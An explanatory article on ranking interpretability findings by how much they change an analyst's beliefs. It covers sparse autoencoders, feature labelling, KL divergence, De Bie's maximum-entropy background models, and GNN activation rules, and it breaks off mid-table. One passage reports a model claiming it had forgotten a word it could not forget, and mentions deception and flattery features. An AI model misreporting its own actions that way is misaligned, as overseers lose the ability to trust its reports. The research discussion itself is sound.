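# Scoring interpretability findings by how much they should change an analyst's beliefs

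## What an interpretability finding claims, and what it would mean to score one

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out which quantities a neural network computes between input and output, and what those quantities stand for. Its typical product is a finding, which is a claim about what some part of a network represents or does, together with the evidence for it. Researchers now produce such claims much faster than anyone can check them. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, advertised 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations in a headline on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

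### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are the network's activations for that input. A language model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it has a separate list of activations for each token, often thousands of entries long. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its activation is one number. A direction is a weighted mix of many entries. The sum of each activation times its weight measures how far the activations point in that direction. A neuron or a direction counts as a feature once someone says that it stands for something.

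Early work looked at neurons and kept running into ones that responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, with the directions almost at right angles to one another. If that is so, somebody has to unmix the concepts before anyone can read them, and the standard tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few active features out of a very large stock. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAE approximates a list of activations x by

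x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … 

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training looks for the values that minimise, on average over many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalises reconstruction errors, the sum penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets their relative weight. Neither term measures whether the features are meaningful. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, therefore treat good reconstruction and the recovery of real structure as separate achievements that need separate tests.

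Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

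In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata questions whether networks need this unmixing and argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the two ends of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study neurons directly and skip the SAE, but they will still have millions of units to name.

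### How a feature gets its label

An SAE returns numbered features without names. The most common way to name one is to read the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this method for neurons and shows that it can mislead badly. The analyst runs a large collection of sentences through the network, sorts them by the chosen neuron's activation, and looks for a pattern in the top ten. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top twenty. For feature 31164353 of their largest SAE, the strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and weaker ones were on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

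A label obtained this way is a guess, and a careful analyst looks for evidence against it. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried C and Scheme, where it also fired. They then tried the same misspelling in ordinary English to check whether it detected typing errors in general, and it did not fire. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, and they settled on the label "errors in code", adding that they had not shown the feature to cover every kind of code error.

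Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models now do much of the work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show a language model 40 short passages on which a feature fires and ask for a description, at a cost of about $200 per million features. Passages where the feature fires most strongly tend to produce a specific label that fits only those passages, while passages drawn evenly from all levels of activation can produce one too broad to mean much. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have AI agents search for features, propose competing labels and test them.

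Another approach starts from the concept. The analyst collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then looks for features that distinguish the two sets. Studies of reasoning often compare step-by-step solutions with direct answers. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual calculation before testing its results. The analyst finds a feature's highest activation at any token in each text, averages these values within each set, and divides the difference between the averages by the pooled standard deviation. The result is Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the largest d as candidates.

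The analyst can also intervene by forcing a feature to a chosen value while the network runs and watching the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they forced the code error feature high, the model produced an error message for a program that had no error. Some features are easier to name by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

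Different kinds of evidence support different claims about a feature. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' proposed grading, a label has weak support if it rests only on selected activating examples, moderate support if it also predicts activation on unseen texts, both positive and negative, and stronger support if it survives counterexamples and near misses. A claim that the network uses the feature in its own computation needs still more evidence. A successful intervention may not be enough, because it shows what happens when someone edits the feature, which may differ from what the network does when left alone.

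### What the usual rankings measure

When there are millions of candidate features, the choice of which to examine becomes part of the result. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their SAEs held "too many features to inspect exhaustively", and they searched mainly by feeding in prompts on topics of interest and noting which features fired. This is a reasonable way to find a feature for deception, but it also means that the features readers hear about are the ones someone looked for.

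Effect size is one common basis for ranking findings. Another is the automated interpretability score, which dates to OpenAI's 2023 paper *language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, then predicted each neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The score reflected how well the predicted activations matched the real ones. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a simpler version used in the test suite SAEBench. A language model writes a description of a feature and guesses which unseen passages activate it, and the score is the share of correct guesses.

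The score has known flaws as a measure of whether the label fits. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the GPT-2 explanations and found that, even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained, precision was 0.64, so about a third of the predicted activations did not occur. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reverses the test by generating new text that resembles a feature's activating examples and checking whether the feature fires. Eight features scored above 0.9 for interpretability and zero on this test, though the way the generated passages began may explain three of the zeros.

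Better tests could fix much of that, but neither ranking would account for what the reader already knows. The finding that a neuron fires on full stops can have a nearly perfect score and a huge effect size even if an experienced researcher learns nothing from it. More than 1,000 of OpenAI's explanations scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI commented that most of these well-explained neurons "are not very interesting".

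Researchers do account for what they already knew, but in prose. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and flattery. They warned that the existence of these features should not be particularly surprising, since the model had surely been trained on countless stories about such things, and should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. In another experiment, they told the model to "forget" a word, which a network of this design cannot do, and the model replied that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before that reply, and forcing it to twice its maximum led the model to reveal the word. They wrote that they might not have predicted that feature's involvement in advance. By their account, the second result was more surprising than the first, but no number attached to either feature records the difference.

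### Belief in bits

We can express a change in an analyst's belief as a change in the probability they assign to a claim. Suppose the claim is that a certain feature responds to deceptive statements. The analyst has seen many such labels fail, so they start at 20%. After an experiment, they raise the probability to 80%.

The information content of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability it had beforehand. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. An outcome with a probability of 20% carries 2.3 bits, one with 80% carries 0.3 bits, and a certain outcome carries none.

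Entropy is the information content the analyst should expect, on average, from learning the truth. At 20% it is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.72 bits. It peaks at 1 bit for a belief of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. At 80% it is again 0.72 bits, so entropy is the same before and after the analyst in the example moves from 20% to 80%, even though the analyst now favors the opposite conclusion.

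Kullback-Leibler divergence can. It compares the new belief with the old one, case by case, and weights each case by its new probability:

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.8) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits

The divergence is zero only if the analyst's beliefs have not changed. It also depends on the direction of the change. A move from 50% to 90% is 0.53 bits, while a move from 90% to 50% is 0.74 bits.

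Interpretability researchers already use these quantities for other purposes. Paulo and colleagues score a feature's label partly by how much it helps a language model predict the texts on which the feature fires, and they measure an intervention's strength by the divergence between the model's outputs with and without it. Both measures use language models' probabilities for text and take no account of what a researcher believed about the network beforehand.

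### Surprise, change of belief and truth

Moving from 20% to 80% changes the analyst's odds on the claim from 1:4 to 4:1. To justify that, the result must be 16 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, a factor called the likelihood ratio. A positive result would have this ratio if the experiment came out positive 80% of the time when such a claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false. Before running that experiment, the analyst should have given a positive result a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20%.

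The result carries 2.3 bits of information, measured by how unexpected it was, and should move belief in the claim by 1.2 bits. For an analyst who updates correctly, the shift in belief can never exceed the information content of the result, but it can be much smaller. Suppose the experiment also prints the exact list of sentences that activated the feature most, and that this list had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing whether or not the claim is true. The list carries 10 bits of information but should not change belief in the claim.

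The calculation above doesn't establish whether the claim is true, and it depends on the assumption that the procedure gives a positive result only 5% of the time when the claim is false. If the actual rate is 80%, the same as when the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should have stayed at 20%. An analyst who assumes 5% will still record 1.2 bits of learning. Testing many features adds to the danger, since a test at the usual 5% level, run on a million features that have nothing to do with deception, would flag about 50,000 of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this reason that interpretability claims are statistical inferences, which researchers should test against explicit alternatives such as a network with random weights.

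The proposal is to rank findings by how much they add to what the analyst already expects. The analyst first writes those expectations down as a probability distribution over what the network might contain, called the background model. Each finding gets a score that rises with its information content under that model and falls with its description length, a measure of the effort it takes to absorb. After the analyst reads the top finding, the background model is updated with it and the remaining findings are rescored, so near-duplicates of what the analyst has already read drop down the list. Data-mining researchers have developed a version in which the background model is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least beyond the stated expectations. A more recent variant elicits the degree of belief in a claim directly, before and after a result, and scores the result by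 the divergence between the two.

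## Modelling the analyst's expectations with maximum entropy

Data mining had the problem of too many findings long before interpretability research did. A program that searches a shop's records for products people buy together can return thousands of patterns, most of them obvious to anyone who works there. In *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995) argued that measures computed from the data alone were not enough, because a pattern that interests one reader may bore another. They gave two reasons a pattern might interest a reader: it is unexpected, or the reader can act on it. Often only one of these applies. If 8% of students return a course evaluation when the usual figure is 60% to 90%, the head of department will be surprised but can do nothing about it.

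They worked out a score only for unexpectedness. The reader lists their beliefs and gives each one a probability. New evidence changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and a pattern's score is the sum of the relative changes. For example, suppose the reader is 85% sure that students rate instructors above their courses. A report that fits this belief raises the probability to 89% and scores about 0.05, while a report that contradicts it lowers the probability to 79% and scores about 0.07. Some beliefs stay fixed whatever the evidence, so if a report counts more replies than enrolled students, the reader should distrust the report.

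De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, objected that this method treats each belief in isolation, and proposed instead a single probability distribution over every dataset the analyst might be looking at. De Bie (2011), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Data Mining*, built a general theory on this idea. It treats data mining as communication between a program that can read all the data and a person who cannot take it all in. The program should send the facts that reduce the person's uncertainty most relative to the effort of reading them.

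### Expectations as constraints

Let x stand for the whole dataset and P(x) for the probability the analyst gives it before seeing it. Nobody can write P down directly. Even a table of ten rows and ten columns, filled with ones and zeros, has about 10³⁰ possible values. But an analyst can state a few expectations, such as "about a tenth of the entries are ones", and each becomes a constraint on P:

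Σ P(x)·f(x) = d

The sum runs over all possible datasets, f(x) is a property of the dataset (here, the share of ones), and d is the value the analyst expects f(x) to have on average.

Many distributions can satisfy the same few constraints. Suppose a table has only two cells, each 0 or 1, and the analyst expects it to contain one 1 on average. Three distributions that satisfy this constraint are equal chances for 00 and 11, equal chances for 01 and 10, and equal chances for all four tables. Their entropies are 1 bit, 1 bit and 2 bits, respectively.

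De Bie chooses the distribution with the largest entropy, which here gives all four tables equal probability. The usual argument for this choice, which goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is that any other distribution adds assumptions. For example, a distribution confined to 00 and 11 adds the assumption that the two cells always agree, which the analyst never stated.

De Bie also gives a less familiar argument, based on codes. Any distribution P defines a code in which dataset x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, so datasets that are likely under P get short messages. The program is given only the constraints that the analyst's beliefs satisfy, so a safe choice is the code whose expected length is smallest in the worst case over all beliefs that meet those constraints. With two cells, the code based on equal chances for all four tables always takes 2 bits. A code designed for 00 and 11 takes 1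 bit if the cells agree, but has no message for 01. For constraints of this kind, the maximum-entropy distribution always gives the code with the smallest worst-case expected length.

The argument from codes is the more useful of the two here because it doesn't require the maximum-entropy distribution to be what the analyst really believes. De Bie concedes that it typically isn't, and calls it a surrogate. Neither argument shows that the constraints are correct. If the analyst expects the wrong density, the background model will have the wrong density too. De Bie accepts this because the model is supposed to represent the analyst's beliefs, including misconceptions, and a pattern that corrects a misconception should score well.

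The solution always has the same form:

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …)

Each constraint has one number λ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Finding the λs is a convex problem, so standard descent methods can reach the answer without getting stuck in a merely local minimum.

### The model for a table of ones and zeros

De Bie worked out the full theory for binary tables, which suit interpretability well. Each row is an input, each column is a feature, and an entry is 1 if the feature fires on that input and 0 if it does not. The later application to graph neural networks also starts from a table of activations in this form. Suppose the analyst knows roughly how many features each input activates and how many inputs activate each feature. These numbers are the expected row and column totals.

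Write D for the table, aᵢ for the multiplier that belongs to the total of row i, and bⱼ for the one that belongs to column j. Setting the derivative of the entropy, with its constraints, to zero gives

log P(D) = constant + Σᵢ aᵢ·(total of row i) + Σⱼ bⱼ·(total of column j)

Each cell contributes to exactly one row total and one column total, so we can regroup the sums by cell:

log P(D) = constant + Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ + bⱼ)·Dᵢⱼ

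A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so P(D) is a product with one factor per cell. The cells are therefore independent of one another. De Bie stresses that nobody assumed this independence: it follows from maximising entropy when the analyst has stated expectations only about totals. The factor for a cell is proportional to 1 if the cell is 0 and to exp(aᵢ + bⱼ) if it is 1, which gives the probability of a 1 as

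pᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢ + bⱼ) / (1 + exp(aᵢ + bⱼ))

The last step is to adjust the multipliers until the probabilities in each row and column add up to the expected totals. Psychologists had used the same formula for decades as the Rasch model, where rows are people, columns are test questions, aᵢ is a person's ability and bⱼ is how easy a question is.

Fitting the model takes little computation. A table with m rows and n columns needs at most m + n multipliers, since rows with equal totals share one. On a 2 GHz laptop of the time, De Bie fitted the model to a retail database of 88,162 transactions and 16,470 products in two seconds.

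### Scoring a pattern

De Bie defines a pattern as any property of the data that narrows the set of possible datasets. If S is the set that remains once the analyst learns the pattern, the pattern's information content is −log₂ P(S). One example is what De Bie calls a tile, a block of cells that are all ones. Because the cells are independent, a tile's information content is the sum of −log₂ pᵢⱼ over its cells.

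After learning the pattern, the analyst rules out every dataset outside S and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 1. This multiplies the probability of each remaining dataset by 1/P(S), so the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones is exactly −log₂ P(S). The two quantities differed in the earlier deception example but are equal here because the beliefs are about the data themselves, and any new fact about the data changes those beliefs. The drawback is that a pattern can have a high score without bearing on any hypothesis about what a feature means.

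Consider an invented table of 100 inputs by 50 features in which 10% of the cells, 500 of 5,000, are ones. A program finds ten inputs that all activate the same two features, which makes a block of 20 ones. One analyst, Ana, knows only the overall density. Every cell in Ana's model has a probability of 0.1, and the block carries

20 × log₂(1/0.1) = 66 bits

Another analyst, Ben, knows the density and also knows that each of these two features fires on half of all inputs. In Ben's model, the cells in those columns have a probability of 0.5, and the same block carries

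20 × log₂(1/0.5) = 20 bits

Information content can't be the whole score, since the most informative message of all would be the entire table. De Bie therefore divides it by a description length, which is the number of bits needed to say which rows and columns make up the block. The code for this treats each row and column as belonging to the block with the same probability q:

(rows + columns in the block) × log₂((1 − q)/q) + (rows + columns in the table) × log₂(1/(1 − q))

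The analyst can choose q to steer the search towards larger or smaller blocks. In the experiments, De Bie set q to the table's density, here 0.1, which gives a description length of 12 × 3.17 + 150 × 0.152, or 61 bits. The description length grows with a block's height plus its width, while the information grows with its area, so large, compact blocks score best.

Suppose the program also finds a fully active block of the same size on two other features. Ben expects these features to be rarer than Ana does, because the two common features account for 100 of the 500 ones, which leaves 400 among the remaining 4,800 cells, or 8.3%.

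| Fully active block, 10 inputs by 2 features | Ana (knows the density) | Ben (also knows two features fire half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| On the two common features | 66 bits, ratio 1.09 | 20 bits, ratio 0.33 |
| On two other features | 66 bits, ratio 1.09 | 72 bits, ratio 1.18 |

Ana has no reason to prefer either block. Ben should read about the rarer features and can skip the common ones.

Even 20 bits may seem too many for Ben. If two features each fire independently on half of 100 inputs, they will coincide on about 25 inputs, and anyone can pick ten of those and report a fully active block. The formula gives that block 20 bits because it uses the probability that those ten particular inputs activate both features, which is far lower than the probability that some ten inputs do. Ranking by information content alone would therefore favor whoever had searched through the most blocks.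 The description length counters this. The table contains about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible blocks of ten by two, so a code that treats them all alike needs at least 54 bits to identify one. Ben would have to read 61 bits of description to learn 20 bits about the data.

De Bie suggests two alternatives to the ratio. An analyst with a fixed capacity should take the most informative pattern that is short enough to absorb, and one who wants to know the whole dataset eventually should subtract the description length from the information content. With subtraction, the block on the common features is worth about 6 bits to Ana and minus 41 to Ben.

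### Rescoring after each pattern

De Bie's update, called conditioning, ranks near-duplicates lower. Once Ana has read about the block, its cells have a probability of 1 in Ana's model and add nothing to later scores. A smaller block inside it therefore scores zero. A ten-by-two block that shares five inputs and one feature with the original block has 15 new cells, so its information content falls from 66 bits to 50.

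Choosing the best set of tiles within a limit on total description length is the budgeted maximum coverage problem, which is known to be hard. A program can approximate the best set by repeatedly taking the tile with the highest ratio and rescoring the others. According to De Bie, wherever the reader stops in the resulting list, the tiles up to that point carry at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the most information that any set with the same total description length could carry. The order in which the analyst reads a given set of patterns doesn't affect their final beliefs.

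Activations are real numbers, and converting them to ones and zeros discards how strongly a feature fired. Kontonasios, Vreeken and De Bie (2013) extended the model to tables of real numbers in *Maximum Entropy Models for Iteratively Identifying Subjectively Interesting Structure in Real-Valued Data*, using the means, variances or histograms of any group of cells as the analyst's expectations. They found that rescoring after each pattern reduced redundancy in the ranking.

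Lijffijt, Kang and colleagues demonstrate the effect in *Subjectively Interesting Subgroup Discovery on Real-valued Targets*. They built a dataset with three hidden clusters, each marked by a label, and had their program rank descriptions of subgroups. The top description's score fell from 48.35 to −1.13 after the program had shown that description and updated the background model. (Scores can be negative for real-valued data because the formula uses probability densities, which can exceed 1.) Two longer descriptions of the same cluster fell from 36.26 to −0.85, while the description of a different cluster kept its score of 47.49 and moved to the top.

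They also ran the program on the 2009 German election results. It first found that districts with few children, mostly in the former East, gave far more votes than average to the Left party. After they added that pattern to the background model, the program found a less familiar one, that the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats were taking votes from each other to an unusual degree in those districts.

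Rescoring can be slow once the cells are no longer independent. On a dataset about mammals with 124 measured attributes, Lijffijt and colleagues needed 14 seconds to update the model with the first pattern and almost 19 minutes for the tenth. Language model layers have far more than 124 dimensions. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) surveys a rival approach that looks for the patterns that best compress the data. It says that maximum-entropy methods, unlike most compression methods, can take in new knowledge as the analysis proceeds. It also describes work on splitting the distribution into smaller pieces to make the calculation feasible.

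### Principal components, p-values and swapped tables

Some familiar methods turn out to be this procedure with particular expectations built in. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a cloud of data points by the direction along which they vary most. De Bie derives it by imagining an analyst who expects the points to centre on a certain mean and to spread equally, with variance 1, in every direction. The maximum-entropy distribution for these expectations is a round bell-shaped cloud. A pattern tells the analyst where each of the n points lies along some direction, as a list of distances z₁, z₂, … from the mean. With natural logarithms, its information content is

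(n/2)·log(2π) + ½·(z₁² + z₂² + …)

If all directions take equally long to describe, the best pattern is the direction with the largest sum of squares, which is the first principal component. PCA is therefore the right method for someone with no idea of the cloud's shape. An analyst who already knows the cloud is long and thin will learn little from being told which way it points. That analyst can add this knowledge to the background model and get a different ranking.

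Ranking results by p-value is also equivalent to ranking them by information content, if each pattern states that some statistic is at least as large as the value observed. The probability of such a pattern under the background model is the p-value, with the background model as the null hypothesis, so a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to about 10 bits. Conditioning the background model on each discovery gives a principled way to update the null hypothesis, where earlier researchers had relied on heuristics, though De Bie admits that the computation may not be feasible.

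In *Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization* (2006), De Bie's closest predecessors, Gionis, Mannila and colleagues, compute p-values by shuffling a table of 0s and 1s. They start from the real table and find two rows and two columns where one row has 1, 0 and the other has 0, 1. They then swap the two rows' entries in those columns, which leaves every row and column total unchanged. After enough swaps, the table is effectively a random one with the original totals. They make many such tables, run the same analysis on each, and count how often the result is at least as extreme as on the real data.

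Their example shows why row totals matter. In each of two tables with 120 rows, columns X and Y both contain a 1 in the same 60 rows and a 0 in the rest. In the first table, those 60 rows are otherwise ordinary. Across 1,000 random versions of this table, X and Y coincided 52.4 times on average and never more than 59 times, giving a p-value of 0.001. In the second table, the 60 rows consist almost entirely of ones. Its random versions averaged 63.2 coincidences, slightly more than the real data, and the p-value was 0.07. A test that used only the two columns would have given the same result for both tables. The equivalent mistake in interpretability would be to link two features because they fire together, when they do so only on inputs that activate nearly every feature.

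Both methods assume the analyst already knows the totals. Swapping preserves them exactly, while De Bie's model preserves them on average. De Bie proves that if we restrict the maximum-entropy distribution to tables with exactly the right totals, all of those tables are equally probable, which is the distribution that swapping aims to sample. De Bie has a formula for a pattern's probability, whereas Gionis and colleagues have to estimate it from random tables. A thousand random tables cannot yield a p-value much below 0.001, or about 10 bits. Ana's block had a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so it would take about 10²⁰ random tables to see one that improbable. A formula also lets a program score each candidate as it searches, while swapping is practical only for checking results already found.

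Shuffling methods can also take into account what the analyst has already learned. In *Tell Me Something I Don't Know*, Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues (2009) ask whether one method's results only reflect what another method has already found, and propose randomization strategies for exploring a dataset step by step.

### Expectations the analyst forgot to state

One objection is that nobody can write down everything they expect. *A Subjective Interestingness measure for Business Intelligence explorations* (2019), which adapts De Bie's measure for people who query company databases, identifies this as the difficulty, because the method needs each user's belief about every possible pattern and an account of how those beliefs change.

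De Bie replies that the process makes up for expectations the analyst leaves out. The program will at first return patterns that the analyst finds obvious, but each one is then added to the background model. Once these patterns cover the missing expectations, the program returns patterns that are new to the analyst. Suppose Ana knew that two of the features fire on half of all inputs but forgot to mention it. If the two fire together on 25 inputs, the block of both features on all 25 has a ratio of 1.53, and the program returns it before any ten-by-two block. Once that block is in the background model, every smaller block inside it scores zero.

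This happens in De Bie's own experiments, although the paper doesn't present them that way. *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* includes a test on abstracts from two data-mining conferences and a medical database, with abstracts as rows and words as columns. The stated expectations were the length of each abstract and the frequency of each word. For the 859 abstracts from one conference, ICDM, the top tile contained the words "support vector machine" and "classification" in 24 abstracts. The next tiles covered linear discriminant analysis, association rules and naive Bayes, all real topics in the field. An older method that ranks tiles by area put "algorithm" and "data" first, then "paper" and "propose".

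"State of the art", "take into account" and "play a role" ranked seventh, ninth and tenth on De Bie's ICDM list. In the abstracts from the other conference, KDD, "state of the art" ranked second. Anyone who reads English already knows that these words go together, but the background model contained only word frequencies, so the method reported the idioms as discoveries.

An analyst can easily tolerate three idioms in ten. The reply less clearly holds for a language model with millions of features, where the analyst's unstated knowledge includes the grammar of several languages and much general knowledge. The neuron that fires on full stops is an early, obvious pattern in De Bie's sense, and there could be very many like it. De Bie doesn't estimate how many an analyst would have to look at, and each one uses some of the limited attention that the method is meant to save.

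An analyst can save time by stating many expectations in one sentence. For the ICDM abstracts, De Bie turned "I know how common each word is" into nearly 5,000 constraints, with values taken straight from the data. No reader knows all those numbers, but De Bie says the background model can also represent whatever the analyst does not care to hear about, known or not. Another option is to infer expectations from behaviour. *Interestingness measures for Exploratory Data Analysis*, a survey by Chanson, Labroche and colleagues, describes a method that estimates a user's beliefs from their past queries, other users' activity and the structure of the database. An analyst with no expectations to state can also start with a uniform distribution, as *Cube Interestingness* (2022) notes, and rely entirely on the updates.

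### Do the scores match what people find interesting?

The score is supposed to track how much a particular person learns, so the natural test is to show people patterns and measure what they learned or which patterns they preferred. De Bie's 2010 evaluation instead relied mainly on De Bie's own reading of the word lists, which De Bie defended by arguing that a subjective measure calls for a subjective assessment. That is a fair point about whose opinion counts, but a measure's designer is a poor choice to judge it.

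De Bie added a more objective test by planting blocks of ones in the three collections of abstracts. Ranking by the ratio of information to description length put the planted block first in every collection at the three largest of four sizes. Ranking by area put it as low as 94th. In the test by Lijffijt and colleagues, the program recovered all three hidden clusters even after random errors flipped up to 22% of the labels. These results show that the scores find structure that departs from the background model, but not whether that model resembles anyone's expectations.

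The wider literature gives some indirect support. Chanson and colleagues report that recent definitions of interestingness for multidimensional databases, which include surprise and novelty, draw on studies of human behaviour. That is a reason to measure surprise, but it is far from showing that people learn more from a pattern with more bits. The survey concludes that nobody has proposed a definitive measure and that surprise has had much less attention than peculiarity. Peculiarity compares a pattern with the rest of the data, so it requires no model of the reader. FORSIED, a European project, later applied De Bie's framework to relational databases, networks and visualisations of high-dimensional data. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* says that the project's approach outperformed earlier methods on some tasks and made others practical for the first time, which is evidence about algorithms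 more than about readers.

### A description of the data at hand

De Bie says the framework is for understanding a given dataset, not the process that produced it. The probabilities in the background model are degrees of belief about what the table contains, rather than estimates of how often something would happen if someone collected another table. De Bie leaves prediction to machine learning and writes that "investigating generalization is not a goal of our framework". Drawing conclusions about new data requires additional statistical assumptions, for instance that the rows are independent samples from one source.

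The basic theory also assumes that every pattern is certain. When the program reports that ten inputs activate two features, the analyst can confirm this in the table. For patterns that hold only with some probability, such as those found in a sample of the data, De Bie sketches an extension that replaces simple conditioning with a Bayesian update.

The 66 bits and the 20 bits measure what Ana and Ben learn about 100 particular inputs. If Ana concludes that the two features belong together in the network, or gives them a common label, she is making a claim about inputs outside the table, and the background model doesn't assign a probability to that claim.

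## The method applied to the activations of graph neural networks

One research group has carried De Bie's method through to the inside of a neural network. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, present INSIDE-GNN, a program that looks for sets of neurons that fire together when a network gives a particular answer. (The paper had circulated as a preprint since 2021, so some of the work that builds on it has an earlier date.)

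The networks in the study are graph neural networks (GNNs), which take graphs as input. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. Each GNN sorts graphs into two classes, such as molecules that cause mutations and molecules that don't. Each has three layers of 20 neurons, so it is far smaller than modern language models.

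### A table of nodes and neurons

At each layer, a GNN has a separate list of activations for each node, much as a language model has one for each token. To compute a node's list, the layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's lists for that node and its neighbours, multiplies the result by learned weights and replaces negative numbers with zero. A node's activations in layer 1 therefore depend on the node and its direct neighbours, and its activations in layer 3 depend on every node within three steps.

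INSIDE-GNN turns each layer into a binary table with a row for every node of every graph and a column for every neuron. An entry is 1 if the neuron's activation at that node is above zero. For a collection of 4,337 molecules with about 30 atoms each, the table has about 131,000 rows and 20 columns. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues reason that the network combines its active neurons to reach a decision, so the 1s mark what matters to that decision. This is an assumption, since a neuron can be active without having much effect on later layers.

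An activation rule pairs a set of neurons with one of the two classes. A node activates the rule if every neuron in the set is active at that node, regardless of whether other neurons are active. A graph supports the rule if at least one of its nodes activates the rule and the network predicts the rule's class for the graph, even if that prediction is wrong.

The background model is De Bie's model for binary tables, with the row and column totals taken from the table. It gives the probability P(v, k) that neuron k is active at node v.

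### The score

Call the rule's set of neurons A. A node that activates the rule carries −log₂ P(v, k) bits for each neuron k in A. If several nodes of a graph activate the rule, INSIDE-GNN uses the one with the most bits, then adds up the graphs:

IC = Σ (supporting graphs) max (activating nodes v) Σ (k in A) −log₂ P(v, k)

The description length depends only on the number of neurons in the set:

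DL = 0.6 · |A| + 1

The subjective interestingness is SI = IC / DL. To find rules that are specific to one class, INSIDE-GNN computes SI separately on the graphs of each class and takes a weighted difference:

score = w · SI (rule's class) − w′ · SI (other class)

The weights compensate for classes of unequal size. If the network puts 400 graphs in one class and 1,600 in the other, the smaller class gets a weight of 4 and the larger a weight of 1.

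Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2022), in *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations*, score a rule by dividing its information in bits by the effort of reading it, which they set at 1 plus 0.6 per neuron. The 0.6 doesn't come from measuring readers' effort. They explain that they chose it to slightly favour shorter rules, following earlier advice to tune the value towards shorter or longer ones. They also say that the fixed 1 doesn't affect the ranking, which is wrong because the score is a ratio. A one-neuron rule with 10 bits scores 6.3 and a two-neuron rule with 18 bits scores 8.2, but without the fixed 1 they would score 16.7 and 15, which reverses their order.

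Description length also has less effect here than in De Bie's version, where it includes the rows a block covers. INSIDE-GNN leaves rows out of the description length, so a rule's score can keep growing with the number of graphs. Suppose two neurons each have a 50% chance of being active at any node, and all 500 graphs in a class contain a node where both are active. The pair has an information content of 1,000 bits and an SI of 455. The subtraction between classes removes the pair if it is just as common in the other class. Much of the filtering therefore comes from the contrast between classes, as it does when researchers rank SAE features by Cohen's d.

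### A worked example

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues illustrate the score with four small graphs, 21 nodes and six neurons. The network puts graphs 1 and 2 in one class and graphs 3 and 4 in the other. Neurons 1 and 6 are both active at nodes 1 and 3 of graph 1 and at node 2 of graph 2, and nowhere else. The paper's table for the background model gives these probabilities:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 6 |
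|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1, nodes 1 and 3 | 0.729 | 0.556 | 0.346 |
| Graph 2, node 2 | 0.999 | 0.762 | 0.474 |

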